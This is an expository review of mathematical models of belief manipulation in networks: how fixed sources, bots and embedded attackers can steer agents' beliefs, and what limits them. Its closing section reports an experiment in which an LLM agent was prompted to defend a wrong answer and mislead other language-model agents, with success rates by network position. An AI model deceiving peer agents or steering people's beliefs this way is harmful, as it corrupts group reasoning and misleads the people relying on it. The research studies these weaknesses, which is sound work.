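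**For agents that hear every group**, the manipulator can always find suitable weights, given the beliefs it wants for the agent's contacts. It can make the contacts' weights as small as necessary and use the sources to reach the target belief. In one example, the target is 0.2 for the agent and 0.3 and 0.5 for its two contacts. Any equal weight of up to 0.25 on each contact works. With 0.1 on each, the contacts contribute 0.08, the first group needs a weight of 0.12, and the second group gets the remaining 0.68.

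The same approach makes the failed pattern of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 attainable. Agent 7 gave agent 6 a weight of 0.3. If it gives 0.1 instead and moves the other 0.2 to the sources, the receiving agents contribute 0.18 rather than 0.34, which is below the target of 0.2. Agent 7 can then reach the target by giving 0.02 to the first group and 0.48 to the second. The pattern failed because agent 7 trusted agent 6 too much, not because the two were linked.

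**Agents that hear some of the groups.** For the answers of groups it cannot hear, the agent depends entirely on its contacts, whose beliefs may make the manipulator's target impossible to reach. Salami and colleagues give an example with three groups in which an agent hears only the first. The manipulator wants it to hold 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. One contact holds 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the other holds 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Everyone the agent hears except the second contact gives the first answer more than 0.1, so the agent can reach 0.1 only by copying that contact. It would then hold 0.4 and 0.5 for the other two answers instead of 0.45 for each.

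Salami and colleagues conclude that the fewer sending groups an agent hears, the harder it is to affect its final belief, and they take this as further evidence that structure limits manipulation. But their conclusion holds only if affecting a belief means being able to move it to any chosen point. An agent that hears only one source adopts that source's belief, which is all the source needs to manipulate it.

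**An agent that hears no group** can only reach a belief within the range of its receiving contacts' beliefs. If theirs are 0.2 and 0.3, its belief cannot be 0.5. When the desired belief is out of range, Salami and colleagues choose the weights that minimise the squared distance between it and the belief the agent would get, with each contact's weight at least 0.01. In this example, the contact at 0.2 gets a weight of 0.01 and the contact at 0.3 gets 0.99.

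The manipulator in that example wanted 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and gets 0.174, 0.272 and 0.271. The two contacts miss their targets too, because their weights assumed that the third agent would reach 0.5. This is a weakness of solving for one agent at a time. If the manipulator first lowers its goal for the third agent to 0.299, the best that the 0.01 floor allows, it can recalculate the contacts' weights so that the contacts reach exactly 0.2 and 0.3. Salami and colleagues mention revising the goal as an alternative but do not work it out for this network.

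It can be easy for sources to set the beliefs of agents they don't reach directly. Salami and colleagues simulate 23 agents, of whom 16 belong to two sending groups and seven receive. The goal is to leave the seven undecided between the two groups' answers, like an audience that trusts two media outlets with opposing views. Only three of the seven give any weight to a source (0.1, 0.6 and 0.1), and the other four hear only fellow receivers. All seven converge to within 0.05 of an even split, which is also the most that an agent with an outside weight of 0.1 can differ from contacts who average 0.5. None of the seven ends up believing the third answer, which is the true one for them, but their private observations could not have helped them because in this simulation they fit all three answers equally well.

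### Splitting a group and moving it

The receivers' links resist manipulation in that they limit how far apart a manipulator can push the beliefs of people who listen to one another. The limit tightens as the members of a group give more weight to one another. If agents 6, 7 and 8 cut their outside weights to 0.03 each, no source could move any of them more than 0.03 from the average belief of that agent and its contacts.

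The same change would not stop a manipulator who wants to move all three agents in the same direction. The weights among the receivers do not appear in the formula for a uniform belief. They affect only the size of the outside weight, and the target belief depends only on how an agent divides that weight among the groups. A manipulator could bring the three agents to 0.99 on the first group's answer with an outside weight of 0.6, 0.03 or 0.001, though a smaller weight would make the change slower.

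A uniform target is also easier to plan. The manipulator has to know the whole table of weights above to bring agents 6, 7 and 8 to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75, but to bring all three to 0.99, it only has to get each agent to trust the first group 99 times as much as the second.

Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, found the same asymmetry in a model with no fixed sources. Each agent stays attached to an internal view, and everyone starts in agreement at 0. An adversary can then change the internal views, as long as the sum of the squared changes is at most $R^2$.

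Suppose there are two agents, and each one's belief is a weighted average of its own internal view, with weight 1, and the other agent's current belief, with weight $w$. If the adversary pushes one internal view to 1 and the other to −1, the link between the agents pulls their beliefs back together, and they end up at $1/(1+2w)$ and $-1/(1+2w)$. That is a third of the intended change when $w=1$ and less than a twentieth when $w=10$. If the adversary pushes both internal views to 1, both agents end up at 1 for any $w$.

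For larger networks, Gaitonde and colleagues measure the damage of a split by adding the variation in final beliefs to the squared differences across links. An adversary can cause damage of at most $R^2/(1+\lambda_2)$, where $\lambda_2$ is a number calculated from the network's links that is small when few links connect one part of the network to the rest. To cause the most damage, the adversary should push opposite views on the two sides of such a bottleneck. For a given total link weight, the most robust network is one where everyone listens equally to everyone else. If the adversary instead wants to move beliefs as far from 0 as possible, it should shift everyone equally, and "the network topology plays no role at all."

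The limit on splitting has some value because some manipulators want to split people. Gaitonde and colleagues cite the US indictment of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which accused it of trying "to sow discord in the U.S. political system", and reports of bots that took both sides in arguments over vaccines and gun reform. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), Tu and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker who knows the links in a network, but nobody's opinions, can still increase disagreement.

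This protection also has a gap, because the people who shape someone's views online may not be the people they live and work with. Gaitonde and colleagues therefore let beliefs form on one network and measure disagreement on another. If the two networks have bottlenecks in very different places, the adversary can cause far more disagreement than if the networks were the same. Two neighbours who get their opinions from different online communities have no link that would pull their beliefs together, so the outside-weight limit doesn't apply to them.

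### The sources' beliefs as a boundary

One limit on moving everyone together is that a receiving agent's final belief cannot be more extreme than that of the most extreme source, because it is a weighted average of the sources' beliefs. Engineers use this property to steer robots. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe containment control, in which a few leaders stand still and the other robots move towards weighted averages of the positions they observe. If every robot responds to some leader, directly or through others, they all end up inside the convex hull of the leaders' positions, the smallest region without dents that contains all the leaders (for three leaders on a flat surface, a triangle). *Containment Control for a Social Network with State-Dependent Connectivity* (2014) proves the same for a social network, provided every follower always has a path from at least one leader. Followers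 who start inside the region never leave it.

Sources can't bring anyone to a belief outside the range of beliefs they state, but this protects members less the more extreme the sources are. Two news outlets that put a probability at 0.4 and 0.6 can't bring anyone in their audience to 0.9. A manipulator, however, can state a belief of 1, which extends the range to 1. The receiving agents' links don't affect the range.

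### Who sets the weights

The receiving agents set their own weights on the sources, so all of this depends on Salami and colleagues' assumption that campaigns can shift trust. If that assumption holds, a campaign could use the calculations to find how much trust each receiving agent would need to place in each group.

The assumption is more plausible for some targets than for others. Bringing agents 6, 7 and 8 to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75 means getting agent 6 to divide its outside weight almost five to one, agent 7 four to three, and agent 8 about three to one, without changing how much any of them trusts the others. Few advertising campaigns are that precise. Whoever runs the campaign must also be willing to let the rival group keep a specified share of everyone's trust. If the two groups are competing, each would rather have all of it, and neither gets to choose the pattern. A campaign that just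 makes the first group more popular with everybody is much more realistic, and the receivers' links offer no protection against that kind.

Holding the total outside weight fixed is also a strong assumption. A campaign that persuades people to trust a source may well make them trust their friends less. Moving only 0.2 of agent 7's trust from agent 6 to the sources was enough to make the impossible pattern possible. If campaigns can shift trust as easily as Salami and colleagues assume, the limits that depend on fixed trust among friends are less secure than the theorem suggests.

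In *Social Learning over Weak Graphs*, a doctoral thesis that includes the attainability theorem, Salami (2019) suggests that receiving agents could respond by ignoring the sources altogether. But Salami notes that the agents may not be able to tell that the sources are misleading them, and that a source might be the one that knows the truth and is trying to guide them to it.

*Steering Opinion through Dynamic Stackelberg Optimization* (2025) models the ordinary agents' response as part of a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and takes into account how the other will react. The fixed sources move first, trying to bring the average opinion to a target with the least effort. The ordinary agents then choose how open to be to outside influence, within set bounds. They prefer to be less open, but they also want the average to reach the target. This makes the game a poor model of people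 defending themselves against a manipulator, whose target they would presumably not share. The target also lies within the convex hull of the sources' opinions, so the limit from containment control still applies.

The attainability theorem also leaves out the cost and duration of a campaign, and it assumes that the manipulator knows how much the receiving agents trust one another. *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics* (2026) removes these simplifications. Its controller alternates between estimating each agent's susceptibility from the agents' behaviour and steering them towards the target. The paper also examines whether the controller can bring the network within a chosen distance of the target by a deadline without exceeding a budget. A pattern that passes Salami and colleagues' test may fail this one, for instance because the agents that need to move give the sources so little weight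 that they move too slowly to meet the deadline.

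## Whether an agent's own observations protect it

The share matrix and the attainability theorem apply to agents who only exchange opinions. Agents who also observe the world might resist manipulation better, because their observations keep contradicting the source. How much better depends mainly on whether those observations bear on the disputed question.

### Total influence and its conditions

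Salami and colleagues (2016) proved that agents who follow the observe-then-average rule can end up with exactly the beliefs that pure averaging would have given them, an outcome they call total influence, or "mind-control". In their model, the truth can differ between groups, as the weather differs between towns. The proof requires each sending group to become certain of its own truth, which happens under nearly the same conditions as in Jadbabaie and colleagues' learning theorem for strongly connected graphs. Only one member needs to give some weight to its own belief, but each member must also sometimes see a "prevailing signal", an observation at least as probable under the truth as under any answer the member can rule out.

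The condition on the receiving agents is much more demanding. Each one's observations must be exactly as probable under every sending group's answer as under the receiving agent's own truth. When this holds, the agent's belief is divided among the sending groups' answers according to the shares, and its belief in every other answer goes to zero, even if one of those is its own truth. If all the sending groups hold the agent's own truth, everyone learns it.

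Salami and colleagues show that agents under total influence forecast their own observations correctly, because the sources' answers predict those observations as well as the truth does. These agents therefore have no reason to become suspicious.

The 2018 paper relies on this result. Its abstract says that influential agents can drive others to particular beliefs "regardless of their local observations or convictions". But in the simulation of 23 agents, each receiver watches a coin whose chance of heads is the same under all three answers. Salami and colleagues therefore show that sources can impose beliefs whatever the receivers see, provided that nothing they could see would help them decide. The theorem does not cover the paper's example of people who believe it is raining while looking at sunshine, because sunshine is more likely when it isn't raining.

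The condition is realistic for some questions, such as who started a distant war, because few people can observe anything relevant themselves. It is much less realistic for prices or the state of the local hospital.

### When the evidence contradicts the sources

The 2016 paper also works through a case that breaks the condition. Agent 3 again gives a weight of 0.1 to agent 1, 0.2 to agent 2 and 0.7 to itself, and the other two are certain of different answers. This time agent 3's coin is informative, landing heads with probability 0.8 under agent 3's truth, 0.4 under agent 1's answer and 0.3 under agent 2's.

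Agent 3's belief never settles. It gives both sources some weight, so it always gives both their answers some probability. Heads favour agent 1's answer over agent 2's and tails do the opposite, so no belief stays the same after both heads and tails. After a long run of heads, agent 3 would give the truth a probability of 0.48, and a single tail would cut that to 0.15. Salami and colleagues conclude that agents 1 and 2 "cannot fully control" agent 3. But agent 3 doesn't learn the truth either. Its weight of 0.3 on the sources always keeps its belief in the truth below 0.7, whereas alone it would have become certain.

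The counterexample leaves open how much evidence an agent needs to escape capture. Take the rain example, in which the ground is dry on 80% of sunny days and 20% of rainy ones. It is sunny every day, but the agent gives a weight of $a$ to a source that is certain of rain and the rest to itself. Suppose the agent's belief in sun has become tiny. A dry day then multiplies this belief by about 4, a wet day divides it by about 4, and averaging with the source multiplies it by $1-a$. In ten typical days, eight dry and two wet, the evidence multiplies the belief by $4^6$, or about 2.3 a day. The belief therefore recovers if $2.3 \times (1-a)$ is greater than 1, so $a$ must be below about 0.56. Above that, the agent becomes certain of rain even though every day is sunny.

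The general measure of evidence here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If observations really follow a distribution $f$ and a hypothesis predicts the distribution $L$, then

$$D[f\,\|\,L] = \text{the average, over observations drawn from } f, \text{ of } \log\frac{f(\text{observation})}{L(\text{observation})}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if the hypothesis gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. On average, each observation adds this amount to the log odds against a false hypothesis. For the dry ground it is 0.8 log 4 + 0.2 log ¼ ≈ 0.83, using natural logarithms, and the agent escapes capture if this exceeds $\log\frac{1}{1-a}$.

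*Discerning media bias within a network of political allies* (2025) derives a condition of this kind for a whole network. Its persuadable agents watch the same coin tosses and listen to one another and to partisans who never change their view. The persuadable agents always learn the coin's true bias if there are no partisans. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how the Kullback-Leibler divergence compares with the largest eigenvalue of the persuadable agents' weight matrix. This eigenvalue is the $\lambda$ that determines how fast sources win under pure averaging, and it replaces $1-a$ for agents who share their observations.

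With evidence, the receivers' own links can therefore help stop a source from wiping out belief in the truth, whereas under pure averaging they only delay the source. In the village of fifty with two outside links, $1-\lambda$ is at most 0.004, so if the villagers all see the same evidence, a signal that points to the right answer only 53% of the time is enough to stop the source.

An agent that escapes capture is still only modestly protected. In the rain example, an agent that gives a source a weight of 0.5 never becomes certain of rain, but it always gives rain a probability of at least 0.5.

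### Discounting one's own observations

Salami and colleagues then ask whether the sources can regain control if agents pay less attention to what they see. They add a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which they call the self-awareness factor. If $x$ is an agent's current belief and $B$ is the belief that Bayes' rule would give it after a new observation, the agent now moves only part of the way:

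$$(1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\,B.$$

It then averages with its contacts as before. At $\gamma = 1$ this is the original rule. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent ignores the observation, so this case can also represent a round in which it observes nothing.

The name is a little misleading, because an agent with a small $\gamma$ holds on to its current belief, including whatever the sources have already put there, and not to the view it started with. Since $\gamma$ can't exceed 1, it can only reduce the role of evidence.

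Salami and colleagues prove that a small $\gamma$ brings total influence back even if the receivers' observations are informative. In the long run, an agent's belief differs from its total-influence value by at most the largest $\gamma$ among the receivers times the average number of steps that a random walk from the agent takes to reach a source. In their simulation of three receiving agents with $\gamma = 0.1$, the beliefs hover around the total-influence values of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.78. This is much closer than the theorem guarantees, since it allows differences of up to 0.22, 0.46 and 0.31 respectively.

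In the rain example with $\gamma = 0.1$, a source needs a weight of only about 0.18 to make the agent certain of rain, compared with 0.56 at $\gamma = 1$. If the agent instead counts every observation at full strength but gets one only every tenth round, the source needs about 0.08. Someone who hears opinions all day and checks the facts occasionally is therefore easy to manipulate, even if each check is quite reliable.

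The factor does not change what the sending groups end up believing. They still become certain of their own truth, as long as their $\gamma$ does not fade to zero.

### Averaging the logarithms of beliefs

These results all depend on agents averaging probabilities. Matta, Bordignon and colleagues (2019), in *Interplay between Topology and Social Learning over Weak Graphs*, study agents who average the logarithms of probabilities instead. Each agent first updates on its own observation by Bayes' rule, which gives $B_j(\theta)$, agent $j$'s belief in hypothesis $\theta$. Agent $i$'s new belief is then

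$$x_i(\theta) \;\propto\; \prod_j B_j(\theta)^{\,w_{ij}},$$

where the sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Log-averaging gives a confident contact more influence than ordinary averaging does. If an agent gives equal weight to a contact who puts a claim at 50% and another who puts it at 99%, ordinary averaging gives 74.5% and log-averaging gives 91%. Honest networks learn faster with log-averaging because it comes closer to adding up log-likelihoods, which is the best way to pool independent evidence. *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* (2026) gives the benchmark for a network without manipulators. If, for each false hypothesis, at least one member can tell it apart from the truth, every member's belief in the false hypotheses shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on Kullback-Leibler divergences.

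With one-way links, the outcome depends on the sources alone. Let $f_\ell$ be the distribution that source agent $\ell$'s observations really follow and $L_\ell(\theta)$ the distribution it expects under hypothesis $\theta$. Receiving agent $k$'s score for a hypothesis is

$$\mathscr{D}_k(\theta) = \sum_{\ell} \omega_{\ell k}\, D[f_\ell\,\|\,L_\ell(\theta)],$$

where the sum runs over the members of the sending groups. The weight $\omega_{\ell k}$ is the group's share in agent $k$ multiplied by agent $\ell$'s own weight in its group's influence vector. Matta and colleagues prove that agent $k$ becomes certain of the hypothesis with the lowest score, provided that there is no tie and that everyone starts by giving every hypothesis some probability.

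The formula doesn't include receiving agents' observations. Each source keeps collecting data, so the logarithm of its odds against a hypothesis grows in proportion to time. A receiving agent's observations also add to its log-odds, but in every round the sources' statements replace some of what it has accumulated. The contribution of its own evidence therefore stays constant on average and eventually becomes negligible next to the sources' contribution, which keeps growing.

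The same growth explains why each agent ends up certain of one hypothesis. If two hypotheses differ in score by 0.2, the odds between them after 100 rounds are about $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million to one. Under ordinary averaging, a receiving agent can instead stay split between two sources forever.

This theorem holds even when the receivers' observations are informative. It therefore supports the phrase "regardless of their local observations" in a way the 2018 simulation does not, though for a different updating rule.

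### A conclusion that nobody promotes

Matta and colleagues work through an example with three hypotheses. Suppose that the observations are normally distributed with variance 1 and the question is whether their mean is 1, 2 or 3. One sending group sees data centred on 1, and another sees data centred on 3. For two such distributions with means $a$ and $b$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is $(a-b)^2/2$. If the first group's share in a receiving agent is $w$ and the second group's is $1-w$, the scores are:

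- mean 1: $2(1-w)$
- mean 2: $\tfrac12 w + \tfrac12(1-w) = \tfrac12$
- mean 3: $2w$

The first group wins only if $2(1-w)$ is below ½, which requires a share above ¾. The second group also needs a share above ¾ to win. If both shares are below ¾, the receiving agent becomes certain that the mean is 2, although neither group believes this and the agent's own data may point to a different value.

The middle answer, a mean of 2, wins because it is each group's second choice. Each group's evidence counts four times as strongly against the other group's answer as against 2. Matta and colleagues compare this to someone who hears equally strong tips for both football teams and bets on a draw. They call the effect "truth is somewhere in between", but nothing in the model makes the middle answer true.

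In one simulation, the first group had three times as many members as the second, and receivers were equally likely to have a link to any source agent. Three receivers became certain of the first group's answer. A fourth, for which the first group's share was only 0.645, chose the middle answer. In another simulation, the groups were the same size, but receivers had a 90% chance of a link to each member of one group and a 10% chance of a link to each member of the other. Every receiver followed the better-connected group, though one preferred the middle answer for the first half of the simulation.

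With normal data of equal variance, these thresholds arise because the agent picks the hypothesis nearest to the share-weighted average of the sources' means. A share of 0.645, for example, gives 0.645 × 1 + 0.355 × 3 = 1.71, which is closest to 2. A group could therefore win with a smaller share by producing data more extreme than any of the hypotheses. If the first group's data are centred on 0, it needs only half of the total influence to make the agent certain of 1. The model allows this because it does not require the sources' data to match any hypothesis, and Matta and colleagues mention that some sources might fake their data.

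The third-opinion effect also requires the agent to consider the middle answer. If the agent considers only 1 and 3, it fully adopts the answer of whichever group has more than half the influence. The effect therefore protects a receiving agent from a source with a share between ½ and ¾ only if the agent can think of a compromise, and the agent then becomes certain of that compromise.

### How long observations hold out

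The receivers' data stop affecting their beliefs because the sources grow ever more confident. A bot that repeats the same number doesn't grow more confident. Under log-averaging, suppose a bot always puts rain at 99% and the agent again sees the dry ground of the earlier example. If the agent gives the bot a weight of 0.1, its log-odds settle around the equivalent of a 95% belief in sun. If the weight is 0.3, the belief in sun is only about 7%. The agent's observations permanently affect its belief here, but whether they outweigh the bot's influence depends on the weight the agent gives the bot.

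Vial and Subramanian (2019), in *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents*, study when bots whose confidence grows over time overwhelm the evidence. In their model, an agent keeps a running count for each side of a question, adds each new observation to the counts, and averages them with those of its contacts. Its belief is one side's share of the total. Every bot behaves like an agent that has only ever seen evidence for the side it promotes, so its count for that side grows as fast as an honest agent's can.

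Ordinary agents in this model learn the truth and later forget it. The outcome on a large random network depends on the time horizon multiplied by the density of bots, roughly the fraction of an agent's contacts that are bots. At the horizon, a typical agent believes the truth if this product is close to zero and whatever the bots promote if it is very large. If one contact in a thousand is a bot, the shift to the bots' opinion takes on the order of a thousand rounds.

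The random walk from the earlier sections explains why. The agent's belief reflects the observations that a walker collects as it moves from contact to contact. These observations are honest until the walker meets a bot, and afterwards they all come from the bot. A short walk will probably miss the bots, but a long one spends most of its time with them. An agent's fresh observations therefore delay capture without preventing it. Vial and Subramanian criticise earlier work for looking only at infinite horizons. Their criticism is fair, because an election campaign may well end before the forgetting starts.

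### Misleading agents who also listen

The situation changes when the manipulators are members of the network. *Social learning under inferential attacks* (Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, 2020) considers a strongly connected network with log-averaging and two possible answers. In an inferential attack, the attackers average their contacts' beliefs like everyone else, which helps them blend in, but deliberately misinterpret their own observations.

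Let $u_k$ be agent $k$'s weight in the influence vector, which they call its centrality. Write $D_k$ for the Kullback-Leibler divergence of an honest agent's observations, a measure of how strongly they favour the truth, and $M_k$ for the average push towards the false answer, in log-odds per round, that an attacker's misreading produces. Everyone, attackers included, becomes certain of the truth if

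$$\sum_{\text{honest}} u_k D_k \;>\; \sum_{\text{attackers}} u_k M_k,$$

and certain of the false answer if the inequality goes the other way. Honest agents' data now count, because their influence reaches the attackers and comes back.

In their simulations, 4 of 15 agents are attackers, and each agent sees a binary signal that points to the truth with a fixed probability. Attackers treat evidence for one answer as very strong evidence for the other. The model limits how strong by not letting them assign any observation a probability below 0.001. A reversed signal therefore shifts an attacker's odds by a factor of up to 999, compared with 4 for an honest agent whose signal is right 80% of the time and 19 for one whose signal is right 95% of the time. Putting the logarithms of these factors into the inequality gives the total centrality that the attackers need, and this agrees with what Ntemos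 and colleagues found:

| Signal accuracy | Centrality attackers need | Random network (attackers have about 0.27) | Star with an attacker at the centre (attackers have about 0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.17 | Network misled | Network misled |
| 95% | 0.30 | Network learns the truth | Network misled |

Better evidence protects members of a random network but not those of a star network, where everyone's information passes through an attacker. Attackers who distorted their observations at random failed to mislead the network's members.

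The limit of 0.001 matters a great deal. In *Deception in Social Learning*, Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues (2021) prove that a single attacker can mislead the network whichever answer is true, if its distortions can be extreme enough and it knows how much evidence the honest agents have in total. The attacker's own observations must also be informative, because it doesn't know the truth either and has to learn from them which answer to promote. If none of the attackers has informative observations, no distortion works for both possible truths. An attacker that only wants to promote one particular answer doesn't need informative observations.

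Attackers also lose influence by listening to honest agents. If an honest agent gives an attacker a weight of 0.2 and the attacker gives 0.2 back, the two have equal centrality. If the attacker gives back only 0.01, its centrality rises to 0.95, and if it stops listening altogether, to 1. The honest agent's evidence then has no weight in the inequality. This is the one-way case that Matta and colleagues studied.

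An attacker's wish to go unnoticed is therefore what holds it back, but this may not limit it much. According to *Detection of Malicious Agents in Social Learning* (2024), sparse attackers often can't be identified from their beliefs alone, and a strongly connected network makes them harder to find because everyone reaches the same conclusion. The paper offers a method for identifying them without changing the network's links.

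## Attachment to one's initial view

An agent can also resist a source without any evidence, simply by holding on to the view it started with. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added this possibility to the averaging rule in 1990. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, each agent permanently keeps some weight on its initial view, called its attachment, and spreads the rest over its contacts. With $\gamma_i$ for agent $i$'s attachment,

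$$x_i(t+1) = \gamma_i\,x_i(0) + (1-\gamma_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

An attachment of 0 gives back the averaging rule, and an attachment of 1 makes the agent a fixed source.

Attachment differs from the weight an agent gives its own current belief. Under pure averaging, that weight only delays a source's influence. Agent A from the earlier example, which starts at 0 and gives 0.99 to itself and 0.01 to a source that holds 1, ends at 1. If A also has an attachment of 0.01, its final belief must satisfy $x = 0.99 \times (0.99x + 0.01)$, so it stops at 0.50. With an attachment of 0.2, it stops at 0.04. Once an agent has some attachment, the weight on its current belief also protects it, because that weight weakens the source's pull but not the pull of the initial view.

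Abedini and colleagues combine the two effects in one number, which I'll call susceptibility here only in the sense of their formula. If an agent with attachment $\gamma$ gives itself a fraction $\alpha$ of its remaining weight, its susceptibility is

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}.$$

Its final belief is $\psi$ times the average final belief of its other contacts, plus $1-\psi$ times its own initial view.

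### The steady state

In the notation of the share matrix, let $\Gamma$ be the diagonal matrix of the receiving agents' attachments and $r_0$ the row of their initial views. The final beliefs are

$$r = \bigl[\,s\,T_{SR}(I-\Gamma) + r_0\,\Gamma\,\bigr]\,\bigl(I - T_{RR}(I-\Gamma)\bigr)^{-1}.$$

Boudourides (2026), in *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks*, derives an equivalent formula and interprets the matrix inverse as a sum over all the paths that influence can take, where each listener on a path passes on only a fraction $1-\gamma$ of what it hears. In the random walk, the walker now stops at each agent it visits with probability $\gamma$, so a source's share is the probability that the walker reaches that source before stopping.

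In the shortened line, a single source A captured both x and y. Agent x gives half its weight to A and half to y, and y copies x. If both start at 0 and have an attachment of 0.2 to that initial view, then x = 0.8 × (½ + ½y) and y = 0.8x, so x ends at 0.59 and y at 0.47. One agent's attachment also protects others. If only y has it, x ends at 0.83 instead of 1, even though x sits next to the source.

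The group also settles quickly. If everyone has an attachment of at least 0.2, the largest gap between current and final beliefs shrinks by at least a fifth every round, so it halves within about three rounds on any network. The village with two outside links, which took hundreds of rounds to give way under pure averaging, would settle almost at once on beliefs much closer to its initial ones.

### A share that shrinks with distance

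Put a source that holds 1 on an infinite line of agents who start at 0. Each agent keeps a weight of 0.2 on its initial view and gives 0.4 to each neighbour. An agent $k$ steps from the source must satisfy

$$x_k = 0.4\,x_{k-1} + 0.4\,x_{k+1}.$$

If each agent's belief is a fixed fraction $\rho$ of its predecessor's, then $\rho = 0.4 + 0.4\rho^2$. The solutions are 0.5 and 2, and only 0.5 keeps beliefs between 0 and 1, so the agents end at 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Under pure averaging, the source would have brought the whole line to 1.

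With a tolerance of 0.05, the source reaches four agents on each side. In an infinite population, the shifts on each side add up to 1, so the total shift equals two complete conversions.

The source's effect still fades with distance when attachment is much weaker, but it reaches further. With an attachment of 0.01, the effect falls by about 13% per agent and halves roughly every five agents. For small attachments, the halving distance is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the attachment, so making attachment a hundred times weaker extends the source's range only about tenfold.

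A cruder limit holds on every graph. If everyone's attachment is at least $\gamma$, the sources' combined share is at most $(1-\gamma)^d$ for a person $d$ steps from the nearest source, because a walker starting there has at least $d$ chances to stop before reaching one. For $\gamma = 0.2$ and ten steps, the limit is 11%. It helps only people who are far from every source, and many groups have no such people.

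### Hub, complete network and leaf

Abedini and colleagues work out the source's share in a star (a hub-and-spoke network whose hub hears everyone) and in a complete network, where everyone hears everyone. The source can be the star's hub, one of its leaves (the outer agents), or any member of the complete network.

Suppose the source holds 1, everyone else starts at 0 and has susceptibility $\psi$, and agents who hear both the source and ordinary agents give the source a fraction $w$ of the weight they place on others. If the source is the hub of a star, each leaf hears only the source and ends at $\psi$. In the complete network, all ordinary agents end at the same belief $x$, where $x = \psi(w + (1-w)x)$. If the source is a leaf of the star, the hub ends at $c = \psi(w + (1-w)\ell)$ and the other leaves end at $\ell = \psi c$.

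Abedini and colleagues then average over all $N$ agents, with the source itself counted at 1:

$$r_{\text{hub}} = \frac1N + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\psi$$

$$r_{\text{complete}} = \frac1N + \frac{(N-1)\,w\,\psi}{N\,(1-\psi(1-w))}$$

$$r_{\text{leaf}} = \frac1N + \frac{w\,\psi\,(1+(N-2)\psi)}{N\,(1-\psi^2(1-w))}$$

The table gives the results for a susceptibility of 0.5. The six-agent groups have equal weights, so $w = 0.2$.

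| Source's position | Six agents, source counted | Six agents, source left out | Very large group, equal weights | Very large group, $w$ fixed at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Complete network | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.06 |

With equal weights, a source's share goes to zero as a complete network grows, because each member hears more and more others. The same happens to a source at a leaf, because the hub hears more and more leaves. A source at the hub keeps a share of $\psi$ however many leaves there are, since each leaf hears only the hub. If the source keeps a constant weight $w$ as the network grows, as a celebrity might, its share instead approaches $\psi w/(1-\psi(1-w))$ in the complete network and $\psi^2 w/(1-\psi^2(1-w))$ at a leaf. A larger network therefore protects members only to the extent that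 it reduces the attention the source gets.

Abedini and colleagues count a group as hijacked when the attacker's share of influence, including its influence on itself, exceeds one half. In a group of six, an attacker at the hub can do this only if the other agents' susceptibility is above 0.4. At a susceptibility of 0.5, an attacker in a complete network needs two thirds of every other agent's attention, and an attacker at a leaf fails even with all of the hub's attention. At 0.9, a leaf needs only 15% of the hub's attention, and equal weights already give it 20%. So a small group of very open-minded agents is vulnerable from any position.

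### When the initial view moves

These results hold only if members' initial views stay fixed. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) studies negotiations in which the outcome of one discussion becomes everybody's initial view for the next, so attachment to the original view weakens with each discussion. If a source at the hub attends every discussion and the leaves have a susceptibility of 0.5, the leaves' views are 0.5 after the first discussion, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third.

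Stubbornness that depends on the outcome can help a lone dissenter. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one of five agents starts at 1 and the others at 0, and all hear each other equally. If all agents keep an attachment of 0.1, repeated discussions bring them to the average, 0.2. If they instead refuse to compromise whenever the last result was too far from their own view, the group ends at 5/7, or about 0.71.

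A strong prior is not the same as attachment either. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's belief as a tally of evidence, to which every remark the agent hears adds one unit. An agent whose initial view counts as 16 units looks stubborn, but after 160 remarks that view makes up only 9% of the tally. In this model, attachment lasts only if the evidence the agent hears fades. If each new remark reduces the weight of earlier remarks by 30%, the heard evidence never exceeds about 3.3 units and the initial view keeps 83% of the weight.

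A manipulator can also target the initial views directly. In *Optimal interventions in opinion dynamics on large-scale, time-varying, random networks*, Cianfanelli, Como and colleagues (2025) consider a planner with a limited budget who changes people's innate opinions, for example through education, to raise the average opinion by a deadline. Attachment helps this planner because it is the weight that the altered view gets in every later round.

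### A test on groups of language-model agents

Abedini and colleagues tested their theory on groups of four to eight language-model agents. They used six models, from Google's Gemini 3 Flash to the much smaller Ministral-3-14B, and two tasks with 100 questions each. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and choosing the right software tool for a request. In each of ten rounds, agents read their contacts' messages and reported a probability for every answer option. The researchers prompted the attacker to treat a random wrong answer as its own belief, keep defending it and rebut the other answers.

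Abedini and colleagues fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to the agents' reported beliefs afterwards; the agents did no averaging themselves. The model explained 85% to 98% of the variation in those beliefs ($R^2$ of 0.85 to 0.98), depending on the language model and task. The fit was worst for Ministral-3-14B. When they fitted the model to the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, $R^2$ ranged from 0.77 to 0.97.

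They then measured how often attacks worked in groups of six. The success rate is the fraction of ordinary agents who start with the right answer and end with a wrong one, on questions the whole group gets right without an attacker. Averaged over models, tasks and prompts, it was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.33 in a complete network and 0.24 with the attacker at a leaf.

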